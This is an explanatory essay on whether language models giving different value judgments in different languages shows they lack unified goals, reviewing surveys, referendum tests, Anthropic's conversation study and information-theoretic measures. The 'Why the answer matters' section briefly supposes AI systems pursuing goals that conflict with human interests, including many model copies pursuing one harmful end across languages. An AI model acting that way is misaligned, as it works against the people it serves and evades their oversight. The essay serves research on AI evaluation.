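# Does cross-lingual value inconsistency show that language models lack unified goals?

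## What would it mean for a language model to have unified goals?

Cross-lingual value inconsistency is the tendency of a language model to give different value judgments when people ask it the same question in different languages. Suppose a user asks a model in English to rate from 0 to 100 how good it is for society when couples live together before marriage, and the model answers 75. When the user asks the same question in Arabic, the model answers 45.

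Those scores are hypothetical, but models' answers do shift with language. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), a study of how well models' answers suit Arab culture, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 averaged 3.92 out of 5 on Arabic prompts and 3.26 on English translations of them. The study infers from such drops that models do not hold the values being tested, since an internalized value would stay the same across languages. That inference is disputable, because a doctor who works in two languages may discuss cohabitation more guardedly with one family than with another while wanting the same things for both. A language model might likewise have the same goals in both languages. It might also have conflicting goals in the two languages, or its answers might not reflect any goals.

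### How developers make a language model

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they have a neural network predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct tokens more probable.

Much of the text comes from the web, where languages have very unequal shares. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). W3Techs (2026) puts Arabic at 0.6%, although it is the sixth most-spoken language in the world according to *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025). Some developers try to correct the balance. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained the model described in *Apertus* on 1,811 languages,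 but languages other than English still supplied only about 40% of its pretraining data.

To predict text well, a network has to model the people who write it and the people they write about. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. A plausible next sentence depends on what each of them knows and wants. The same holds for speeches and web forums, so one network learns to reproduce many characters, called personas. An Arabic religious forum and an English advice column have authors with different opinions about cohabitation, and a network that predicts both well can write as either.

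The second stage, post-training, turns this predictor into an assistant. In instruction training, developers give the network dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforce the replies they want, such as helpful and accurate ones. Many also attempt character training, to give the assistant a particular temperament and set of values. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has written a "constitution" describing the character it intends, though Anthropic's *Persona vectors* calls shaping character "more of an art than a science". Post-training covers fewer languages than pretraining. For Apertus it covered 149, leaving more than 1,600 pretraining languages without examples of how the assistant should behave.

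Marks and colleagues favour the account that post-training refines one persona, the Assistant, which then answers by default, and leaves the other personas in place. They are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this explains, so it is unclear whose goals "the model's goals" would be. One view is that the network is like an operating system with no goals of its own, so any goals belong to the Assistant running on it. Another is that the network is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, which has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. The router view is intermediate. It holds that a simple mechanism selects among personas, and that the selection may serve a goal no single persona has, such as keeping users engaged.

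The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to one thread of conversation. If he is right, the Arabic chat and the English chat involve two entities, and a disagreement between them is no more a self-contradiction than one between two people. Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", terms that leave open whether models have genuine minds. "Preference" and "goal" have the same sense below.

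### From an answer to a goal

The 75 and the 45 are expressed values, meaning value judgments that a model states or shows in its answers, whatever their cause. Inferring goals from expressed values takes several steps, and each step needs its own evidence.

A preference ranks one outcome above another. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows a distinction from economics between stated and revealed preferences. A model's stated preferences are the principles it sets out when asked in general terms, and its revealed preferences are the pattern in its decisions in concrete cases. The two often differ in people, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that they also differ in language models. A score of 75 therefore doesn't show what the model would advise a couple who asked whether to sign a lease, and a researcher would have to observe its choices to find out.

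A disposition is a standing tendency to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break when struck, but not if it is wrapped in packing material. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives two descriptions of this case. Some philosophers hold that the wrapped glass is still disposed to break when struck and that the packing masks the disposition. Others hold that the glass is disposed only to break when struck without packing. The hypothetical model's two scores are consistent with either kind of description. Perhaps the model approves of cohabitation and something about Arabic prompts masks the approval, or perhaps it has only a tendency to approve when asked in English.

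A response also doesn't prove that the matching disposition exists. The encyclopedia includes an example from the philosopher David Lewis in which a man who hates styrofoam tears apart a styrofoam dish whenever he hears someone strike it. The dish breaks when struck, even though it isn't fragile, because the man breaks it. Similarly, the wording of a question may produce an answer that looks like the effect of a value. Evidence for a disposition has to come from many trials under varied conditions, which show what the response depends on.

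*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes the usual conception of a goal as a cognitive state that combines flexibly with knowledge of the world to organize purposeful behaviour. This flexibility distinguishes a goal from a habit. A model with the goal of discouraging cohabitation would give it a low score when asked to rate it. It would also find drawbacks in the lease when a couple asked for help with one, and if that failed it would try something else. The evidence for a goal is a range of actions that tend towards the same result. Goal-directedness is the degree to which the pursuit of some end explains and predicts a system's behaviour. A system has unified goals if one set of ends guides its choices across contexts, including across languages.

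A system with unified goals can still behave differently in different situations, just as a chess player whose only aim is to win makes different moves in different positions. Different answers across languages count against unified goals only if a system with fixed goals would have no reason to change its answer when the language changes.

Economists and decision theorists have a compact way to represent a set of preferences, the utility function: an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Take three outcomes for a couple. They live together and later marry (L), they marry first and then live together (M), or they separate (S). Suppose that in English the model chooses L over M, M over S, and L over S. Then the numbers

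u(L) = 3, u(M) = 2, u(S) = 1

represent its choices, and so would 100, 7 and 0, since only the order counts here. Had the model chosen S over L while keeping the other two choices, no assignment would work: u(L) would have to exceed u(M), which exceeds u(S), which exceeds u(L) again. Preference coherence is the degree to which choices fit together, for example without such cycles, so that one ranking can represent them.

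Now suppose that in Arabic the model chooses M over L, and either of them over S. These choices are just as coherent, and a utility function with M at 3, L at 2 and S at 1 fits them. But no single function over the three outcomes fits both languages, because it would have to put L above M and M above L. One function could fit both if "advising an Arabic-speaking couple to marry first" and "advising an English-speaking couple to marry first" counted as separate outcomes. The drawback is that a utility function can be fitted to almost any behaviour if outcomes are divided finely enough.

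### Three readings of the two scores

On the one-disposition reading, a single stable tendency produces both scores, and the language affects only how it shows. For example, the model might tend to give answers that suit the reader and use Arabic as a clue to who the reader is. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein similarly suggest that different outputs across sessions might all come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

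If the model adapts to its reader, the scores should follow the reader more than the language. A user who says in both languages that she grew up in Stockholm should get roughly the same score twice. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) builds this test into its definition of inconsistency. Let M(u, x, l) be the model's response to a user with identity u who puts question x in language l. The model is inconsistent if, for the same u and x, there are two languages for which

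M(u, x, l₁) ≠ M(u, x, l₂),

where the inequality means a difference in meaning and not merely in words. A gap that survives this test counts against adaptation to the reader. It does not count against every single disposition, because a tendency to answer as writers in the prompt language usually do would pass untouched. The one-disposition reading therefore says little until its defenders name the disposition and say in advance when it should show.

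The several-value-sets reading holds that the network has absorbed one set of values from Arabic text and another from English text, and that the prompt language (the language in which the user writes) selects between them. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) calls this the multitude hypothesis: the model answers as if it contained many monolingual models with divergent values. The paper contrasts this with a polyglot hypothesis, on which the model gives the same answer in every language. The polyglot hypothesis is stricter than the one-disposition reading, which allows the answers to differ. If the several-value-sets reading is correct, answers within each language should agree across rewordings and tasks, and the gap between the Arabic and English answers should remain when the user's identity is held fixed. Goldstein and Levinstein consider a still finer division,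 in which every session produces a new agent. On this view, an agent playing chess has the goal of winning and no goals concerning the poetry that another session wrote the day before.

On the no-stable-values reading, the model has no stable value behind either score, and both scores result from how the question was asked. If so, within-language variation (differences in answers in one language, caused by chance, wording or answer format) should be about as large as between-language variation (differences that depend systematically on the language). Reordering the options in English should then change the answer about as much as translating the question does. Labat and colleagues tested more than thirty models, and most of them did change their answers after changes as slight as reordering the options. Among the steadier models, some questions got the same answer in all eight languages of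 the study and others got answers that depended on the language, so different readings may be true of different questions.

Contradictory answers alone are weak evidence that a model has no stable values, because they can also result from a conflict between two strong tendencies. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, said in the same answer that this was incorrect and then that it was correct. Their best guess is that the network was trying to portray a character who is knowledgeable but also says "no" to simple yes-or-no questions.

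### Why the answer matters

In a familiar argument about AI risk, a capable system has some goal that conflicts with human interests and finds ways to advance it in whatever situation it meets. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that much of this discussion tacitly assumes that AI systems will have goals. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan and others have pointed out that a slight change in a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see the outputs as means to a single end. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Differences in a model's behaviour between languages seem to be a striking example of this instability.

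Still, some risks require much less than having the same goals in every language. A model that pursues a harmful end throughout one long task can do damage even if it would have acted differently in another conversation. Unified goals would make that pursuit more persistent, because many copies of the model, working in many languages, would pursue the same end without having to agree on it.

Developers who test safety mainly in English have reason to care which reading is right, because inconsistent values limit what a safety test can show. Test results for ability already fail to carry over between languages. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) measured how accurately models call software tools, and found that on tasks with 80 to 90% accuracy for English prompts, accuracy often fell to 40 to 60% for Arabic ones. If honesty or the refusal of dangerous requests varies in the same way,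 a good result in English shows only how the model behaves in English. On the several-value-sets reading, the remedy is to test each language separately. On the one-disposition reading, developers could instead look for the conditions that change the behaviour, and language may be only one of them. If the model has no stable values, even rewording the English test might change the result.

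## How much do a model's stated values change with the language of the question?

Some models give nearly the same value judgments in every language researchers have tried, while others change their answers on half the questions. The estimates also depend on whether researchers count only different verdicts or also differences in tone.

### The first surveys

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compiled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They put the questions to an early Anthropic model and recorded the probability it gave to each option. They then compared these probabilities with the shares of people in each country who had chosen that option. The similarity between a model m and a country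 c was

S(m, c) = the average over all questions of [1 − D(P_m, P_c)],

where P_m and P_c are the model's probabilities and the country's shares for one question. D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 when the two match exactly and grows as they diverge.

In English, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers then had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. Asking in a given language did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak that language. When asked in Russian, the model still answered more like Americans than like Russians.

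Naming a country in the prompt clearly changed the model's answers. When asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model by default gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8%. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would respond, the probability was 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russian respondents had chosen that answer. On another question, when asked how someone from Turkey would respond, the model chose to let the government prevent public calls for violent protest, as 57% of Turkish respondents had, but it chose free speech when the question was asked in Turkish.

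Asking this model questions in Turkish did not make it answer as most people in Turkey would. Its answers may still have differed from those it gave in English, because an answer can change with the language without moving closer to any country's opinion.

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, compared each model's answers across versions of the same question. They had GPT-4 write questions about topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan and translate them, which gave about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics in four languages. The translations kept the original country, so a question about American immigration policy was still about America in Japanese. Their measure of inconsistency is 0 when a model gives the same probabilities to every version of a question, and about 0.46 when it switches completely from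 supporting something to opposing it.

By this measure, the larger models were relatively consistent across translations, as they were across rewordings and across related questions on one topic. Moore and colleagues also tested 165 people and found the larger models at least as consistent. That comparison was only in English, so it doesn't show how consistent bilingual people would be across languages.

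Inconsistency varies widely between topics, which the averages don't show. On related English questions, the chat version of Meta's Llama 3 had an inconsistency of 0 for women's rights and about 0.4, close to the maximum, for euthanasia. Some of the inconsistency on euthanasia may be reasonable, since a person can think it morally acceptable and still oppose legalizing it. The human participants' inconsistency varied between topics in a similar way. If a model's answers about euthanasia already vary this much in English, changing the language could easily shift them further.

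### Scores and advice from newer models

An informal test in March 2026 closely resembled the example of the 75 and the 45. Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini) and two Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6) scored sensitive topics from 0 to 100 for how important and positive they are for society. The prompts were in four languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, and each score was the mean of 20 answers. With Arabic prompts, the models generally gave lower scores to homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion, and higher scores to religion in general, Islam and Christianity. Scores for gender equality, democracy and free speech were comparatively stable. With Chinese prompts, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 gave homosexuality relatively high scores.

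Most of the shifts were much smaller than 30 points. The standard deviation across languages, which measures how far scores spread around their average, had a mean of 6.0 points for GPT-5.4, 6.9 for Opus 4.6, and 4.2 for each of the two smaller models. The greater spread in the larger models was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). A difference at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if model size had no effect. A small spread doesn't always indicate steady opinions. Sonnet 4.6 gave almost every topic a score between 60 and 70, whatever the language, and in Hindi it refused all 20 times.

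In *Do AIs think differently in different languages?*, an article for the magazine The Argument, Piper (2025) tested models with 15 questions based on the World Values Survey, some rewritten as requests for advice. Piper paid human translators to translate the questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and asked ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times per language.

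Most of the answers were similar across languages. When a woman wrote that her husband had hit her and asked if it was her fault, every model answered no in every language. When a parent wrote about a gay son and added "I don't believe in that", ChatGPT in both Arabic and English advised against judging him.

DeepSeek was the clearest exception. A user wanted to join a protest against new labour laws, but her sister thought it was dangerous. In English, DeepSeek helped her reassure the sister. In Chinese, it did that but also reliably tried to talk her out of going, and in one answer it suggested lawful petitions instead. ChatGPT also advised on the protest in Chinese, so the language alone does not explain the difference.

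Other differences were harder to attribute to culture than they first seemed. When Piper asked which qualities children should learn at home, ChatGPT listed good manners first in Chinese and tolerance first in English. But DeepSeek consistently put tolerance first in Chinese, which counts against explaining the difference by the values in Chinese writing. Piper concludes that people should be slow to offer cultural explanations for what is often random variation.

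Piper also noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked out its answers in English and then translated them into the language of the prompt. Similar answers to an Arabic and an English prompt may therefore be weak evidence of how the model would judge if it reasoned in Arabic.

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026) also found little difference between English and Chinese in a larger comparison, *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*. They asked four models whether they agreed with 281 statements from a debate website, then converted the answers into scores from −2 to +2 on six cultural dimensions devised by the social scientist Geert Hofstede, such as acceptance of unequal power. For most models and dimensions, the scores did not differ significantly between the two languages. GPT-4.1 was one exception. Its score for long-term orientation (willingness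 to give up something now for later benefit) was 0.18 in English and 0.64 in Chinese. However, each score is an average over many statements, so opposite changes on different statements could cancel out.

Models whose stated values change with the language don't all shift in the same direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) examined 840 responses to personal dilemmas across ten countries and seven languages. It found that GPT-5.4 gave similar answers in every language. In a country's native language, Claude gave more collectivist advice than it did in English, while Gemini gave more individualist advice. If models simply adopted the values of each language's speakers, Claude and Gemini should have shifted in the same direction.

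Such differences make it hard to rank models. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places respondents on an economic and a social axis. Depending on the axis and the language, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order between English and Spanish or French. The broad pattern remained with independent translations. Two models with similar scores can swap places after a tiny shift, so the reversals do not measure how far any model moved. However, a finding such as "this model is to the left of that one" may hold only in the language of the test. *Clash of Languages* (2026) likewise reports that the political neutrality of models shifts with the prompting language.

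### Voting in four languages

Switzerland is an unusually good place to test this because its government publishes a booklet about each federal referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave nine leading models the booklets for 48 referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026 and told them to answer only yes or no. In the main experiment, the models saw a short official summary of each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98% of these questions in German, so Barmettler left it out of the main analysis.

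The results for the other eight models varied enormously:

| Model | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh | Same answer in all four languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
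| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

The last column needs some care, because a model that nearly always votes no will agree with itself most of the time. Suppose a model voted at random, but with GPT-5.4's share of yes votes in each language. Its four answers would match with probability

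(0.48 × 0.48 × 0.46 × 0.46) + (0.52 × 0.52 × 0.54 × 0.54) ≈ 0.13.

GPT-5.4's 97.9% is far above that, so its answers clearly followed the proposals. The same calculation gives about 61% for Grok, which makes its 83.3% much less impressive.

Barmettler found that language had a statistically significant effect only on Llama and Mistral. Llama voted yes on 94% of the proposals in Italian. Yes was the progressive vote in 23 of the 48 referendums and the conservative vote in 17, so Llama must have supported most proposals of both kinds. That looks more like a tendency to say yes in Italian than a set of Italian political values. Mistral mostly voted no in German and yes in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. But it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions, and its share of yes votes would fall from 82% to about 48% if the refusals counted as no.

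The differences did not match Swiss regional voting patterns either. German-speaking and French-speaking regions have long voted differently on European integration, welfare and the military. The gaps between the models' German and French answers did not correlate significantly with the gaps between those regions' votes (ρ = −0.23, p = 0.11). With only 48 votes, the test had little better than an even chance of detecting a moderate correlation.

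Consistency in this experiment may also come from memorization. GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning majority in 97.9% of the referendums, and news reports of the results were probably in its training data. A model that has memorized a result can repeat it in any language, whatever its values. Barmettler compared votes before and after the models' release dates and found no significant drop in agreement with the public, but there were few later votes, with only eight each for Llama and Command A. Memorization can't explain why Mistral's answers changed between German and Romansh, since a memorized result would be the same in both.

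The study also compared these votes with answers to Smartvote, a questionnaire of 75 policy questions that helps Swiss voters find like-minded candidates. Barmettler gave it to 66 models in German and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the National Council. Like many earlier studies, this one placed the models left of centre. They generally agreed most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party.

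On the Smartvote questionnaire, the eight leading models agreed with the Social Democrats more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, by 4 percentage points, but on the referendums they agreed more with Die Mitte, by 22 points. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which side it would favour in the referendums (ρ = −0.25, p = 0.55).

Barmettler prefers the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a concrete bill has drawbacks. This fits Grok and Mistral well, since they rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Part of the difference may come from the answer format, because Smartvote allows "rather yes" and "rather no" and the referendums did not. Both sets of answers were in German, so the models' apparent politics changed a good deal without any change of language. Language is therefore only one of the conditions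 that affect the values models express.

### Claude in ordinary conversations

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, examined real conversations rather than answers to a questionnaire. In each of the 309,815 conversations, a user had asked Claude for help with something subjective, such as whether to take a new job. The sample came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. It included roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude's website.

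The researchers began with 3,307 values from an earlier study and grouped them into 339. A Claude model then marked each of these as present or absent in Claude's side of every conversation. It also recorded the task, the topic and the values that the user expressed. Next, the researchers looked for values that tend to occur together. Replies with warmth in them, for instance, often contain encouragement as well, and less often contain rigour. This produced four axes, each running between two groups of values:

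| Axis | What lies at each end | Languages that lean most to each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference and caution | Accommodating the user's wishes; guarding against risk | Arabic; English |
| Warmth and rigour | Encouragement and care; accuracy and precision | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth and brevity | Explaining in detail; doing only what the user asked | English; Arabic |
| Candour and execution | Openness about uncertainty; a polished, confident result | Dutch; Indonesian |

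The languages differed most on warmth and rigour and on candour and execution. The researchers adjusted the results statistically for task, topic and the user's own values. Without that adjustment, Claude might seem warmer in Hindi only because more Hindi speakers wanted comfort. The adjustment can't remove every difference between users, and Anthropic mentions age, profession and region as other possible influences.

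The four axes together capture about 15% of the variation between conversations that remained after these adjustments. That figure includes every difference along the axes, and most of those are between conversations in the same language or with the same model, so it is not the share of Claude's values that language explains. Anthropic calls the differences between its models small compared with the variation across conversations. Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, for example, were 0.37 standard deviations apart on the axis of depth and brevity. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus conversation would show more depth than a randomly chosen Sonnet one about 60% of the time.

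The labels may also be biased. The Decoder reports that Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, assigned them, and it might label ordinary Hindi politeness as special warmth. Anthropic checked for this by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, but could not rule out some remaining bias.

Anthropic says it doesn't know which properties of the training data cause the differences, or how much of the variation is desirable. It has not measured how the differences affect users. According to The Decoder, it describes only patterns in the replies and avoids attributing the values to Claude as an agent. The study is therefore about expressed values and doesn't establish whether one disposition underlies them.

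### Tone and verdict

Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. If both replies advise against investing but the Hindi one opens with praise, the difference in tone is weak evidence of conflicting goals.

But suppose the Russian reply says the revenue estimate is wrong and the Hindi reply doesn't. The Hindi speaker might then go ahead with a plan that the Russian speaker abandons. Anthropic's axis of warmth and rigour covers both cases, since rigour there includes correcting details and challenging assumptions. The averages cannot show how often a warmer reply was also less informative.

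A model's score can change with the language without changing its advice. Its score for homosexuality could fall from 85 to 70 in Arabic and remain favourable, and the model could still advise a parent to accept a gay son. That would reconcile the lower Arabic scores of March 2026 with the steady advice that Piper received, although the two tests used different models. A yes-or-no vote, however, can exaggerate a small change. Barmettler set the models to give their most probable answer, so a model that leaned 51% towards yes in German and 49% in French would count as having changed its vote.

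In these tests, the answers that change most with language are about sexual morality and religion, along with protest in DeepSeek's case. Answers about gender equality, domestic violence and democracy change little, even where people disagree. Many people in the World Values Survey say that men make better leaders than women, but the models Piper tested strongly disagreed in all six languages, so they are more uniform on that subject than the speakers of those languages. Labat and colleagues also found that answers to some questions varied more than answers to others.

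The differences between models are at least as large as those between topics. Of 48 Swiss referendums, GPT-5.4 changed its vote on one and Mistral on 24, so a conclusion about language models drawn from either would be wrong about the other. The same model can also look consistent or inconsistent depending on the measurement. Claude Opus 4.6 cast the same vote in four languages on 93.8% of the referendums, yet its scores had the widest average spread of the four models that scored topics from 0 to 100.

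## How much of the change is translation, answer format or chance?

When a model rates cohabitation 75 in English and 45 in Arabic, more than the language has changed. A translator chose the Arabic wording and could have chosen another. The model may have refused some of the Arabic prompts. If it had to pick from a list, the order of the list may have affected its choice. The 30-point difference is evidence about language only if the score would have changed much less had the language stayed the same.

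### Translation

Levy Yeyati and colleagues tested how much the choice of translation matters. Their main results used the official Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass. With these, 13 of the 30 differences between languages were robust, meaning that they did not depend on a few particular statements. They then retranslated the English questionnaire with DeepL, a machine translation system, and 55 of the 62 Spanish statements differed from the official version. Twelve of the 13 robust differences kept their direction and stayed robust with the new translations.

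Rewording the questions had larger effects. The researchers translated each version into German and back, which changed the phrasing of most statements but roughly kept their meaning. With the official wording, GPT-3.5 was 2.1 points further right on economics in Spanish than in English, on a scale from −10 to 10. The new wording eliminated that gap and reduced the model's gap between French and English from 4.8 points to 2.6. In English alone, the new wording moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, shifts as large as many of the differences between languages.

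Researchers who have only one translation often check it by machine. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) translated its scenarios back into English and found that they closely matched the originals in almost every language, with a weaker match in Zulu. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared numerical representations of sentences and found that translations of the same moral scenario lay close together. It concludes that translation is unlikely to be the main cause of the differences between languages. These checks catch gross errors well, but they can miss a change of connotation. For example, if the Arabic word for "duty" sounds more religious than the English one, translating it back into English will still produce "duty".

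A single mistranslated word can also change the task a model is given. *Clash of Languages* prompted models to write passages "supporting" a policy, "critical of" it or simply "about" it. Claude Opus 4.7 translated these and similar words into 15 languages. An automated check flagged 29 of the 225 translations for possibly turning support into opposition or neutrality, or the reverse. Human reviewers had not yet established how many were wrong.

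### Refusals

Refusals can create a difference between languages even if the model's opinions are the same in both. Suppose a model would approve of six out of ten practices in either language. It answers all ten questions in English, but in Arabic it refuses to discuss four of the six practices it would approve of. Its approval rate among the questions it answers is then 60% in English (6 of 10) and 33% in Arabic (2 of 6).

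The example is realistic because models tend to refuse the questions on which values differ most. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked twelve models ten questions from a large international values survey. However they worded the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused to say whether homosexuality or abortion was justifiable. Refusals also depend on the language. In Barmettler's Swiss test, Grok refused 50–73% of the longer prompts in French and 22–27% in German.

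A researcher who leaves out refusals is comparing different sets of questions. To deal with this, *Clash of Languages* dropped a topic in a given language for all eleven of its models if any of them refused a prompt on that topic in that language. Language still had a larger effect than the choice of model, so refusals don't explain that result.

### A survey with 5,760 versions of each question

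Labat and colleagues built the Multilingual European Value Survey to avoid machine translation and to measure the effects of answer format. They took the questions from the European Values Study, whose human translators had already prepared them for interviews. Their survey has 142 questions in Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. The experiment used 24 of them, each with five answers, for example from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly".

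Each questionnaire was written for a particular country, so even with human translation, the country may change along with the language on a few items. One British item asks whether employers should give British people priority over immigrants when jobs are scarce. A German version for use in Germany would naturally ask about Germans.

For each question, the researchers created every combination of:

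- the 120 possible orders of the five answers
- the eight languages
- letters or numbers as labels for the answers
- three endings for the prompt (nothing, a space or a new line)

This gives 120 × 8 × 2 × 3 = 5,760 prompts per question. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the answer label that the model rated most probable as its next token. A given prompt therefore always produces the same answer, so none of the variation in this experiment comes from random sampling.

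They first gave ten questions to more than thirty models whose weights are public. For each model, they calculated the share of the 5,760 answers that matched its most common answer. Random guessing would give about 20%. Only seven models, all instruction-trained, exceeded 40%, and only these seven received the other 14 questions. Llama 3.1 70B was the most consistent. Its most common answer made up 59% of its answers on average over all 24 questions. The figure was 77% when "agree strongly" and "agree" counted as the same answer, as did the two kinds of disagreement.

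The 59% figure cannot show whether the polyglot hypothesis (the same answer in every language) or the multitude hypothesis (a settled answer in each language, but not always the same one) is right. A model whose answers differ only between languages can get the same figure as one that has no settled answer in any language.

### What mutual information measures

To separate these cases, Labat and colleagues used two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable a model's responses are:

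H(R) = −Σ p log₂ p,

where R is the response, p is the share of prompts that get a particular response, and the sum runs over all the responses. If a model always gives the same response, the entropy is 0. If it gives two responses equally often, the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss.

Mutual information measures how much of this uncertainty disappears once the language is known:

I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L),

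where L is the language and H(R | L) is the average entropy within each language.

Suppose a model always agrees with a statement in four languages and always disagrees in the other four. Half of its responses over all the prompts are "agree", so H(R) = 1. Its response never varies within a language, so H(R | L) = 0 and the mutual information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Suppose a second model tosses a coin for every response in every language. Half of its responses are also "agree", so H(R) = 1. But knowing the language doesn't help to predict the response, so H(R | L) = 1 and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The two models look equally inconsistent overall, but the multitude hypothesis describes only the first.

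Real models fall between these extremes. If a model agreed with a statement 80% of the time in four languages and 20% of the time in the other four, the mutual information would be about 0.28 bits. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged close to that, at 0.276 bits. With responses merged into agree, neutral and disagree, its answers had an average entropy of 0.86 bits, so language accounted for roughly a third of the variation.

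Mutual information varied widely between questions. For Qwen2.5-72B, it was 0.67 bits on whether people need a job to develop their talents and on whether having children is a duty to society. It was 0.57 bits on whether adult children have the main duty to care for a seriously ill parent. But it was only 0.03 bits on whether men have more right to scarce jobs than women, and 0.10 bits on giving up part of one's income to prevent pollution. The other consistent models were broadly similar. Their answers varied by language on work and family duty, but were nearly the same in every language on sex discrimination in hiring and on paying for the environment.

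A low score doesn't always mean that a model has a steady opinion, since the coin-tossing model also scores 0. Llama 3.1 70B shows the difference:

| Statement | Entropy (bits) | Mutual information with language (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Men have more right to scarce jobs | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| People need a job to develop their talents | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Many claims about environmental threats are exaggerated | 1.36 | 0.12 |

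The model gave nearly the same answer to every prompt about men's right to jobs, as the polyglot hypothesis predicts. Language explained more than half of the variation in its answers about the need for a job, which fits the multitude hypothesis. Its answers about environmental threats varied widely within each language, so neither hypothesis fits and the model seems to have no settled answer. One model can match all three readings of the 75 and the 45, depending on the question.

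### Is language more important than option order?

Labat and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between responses and the order of the options. They reported it both in bits and in a normalized form:

| Model | Language (bits) | Order (bits) | Language (normalized) | Order (normalized) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.276 | 0.238 | 0.120 | 0.057 |
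| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.199 | 0.227 | 0.083 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.238 | 0.258 | 0.098 | 0.059 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.353 | 0.260 | 0.146 | 0.060 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.214 | 0.209 | 0.088 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.258 | 0.261 | 0.104 | 0.059 |

Measured in bits, order scores higher than language for four of the seven models. After normalization, language scores higher for all seven, so Labat and colleagues conclude that language is the most informative feature they varied.

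Adjusting the figures made sense because small groups tend to look more distinctive than they are, just as ten coin tosses are more likely than a thousand to give 70% heads. With 120 orders and only eight languages, each order has 48 prompts and each language has 720, which inflates the unadjusted score for order.

But normalization also favours language for another reason. The formula is

normalized score = 2 I(R; X) / [H(R) + H(X)],

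where X is either language or order. H(X) is log₂ 8 = 3 bits for language and log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits for order. If both had exactly the same effect on the responses, language would therefore get a normalized score about twice as high.

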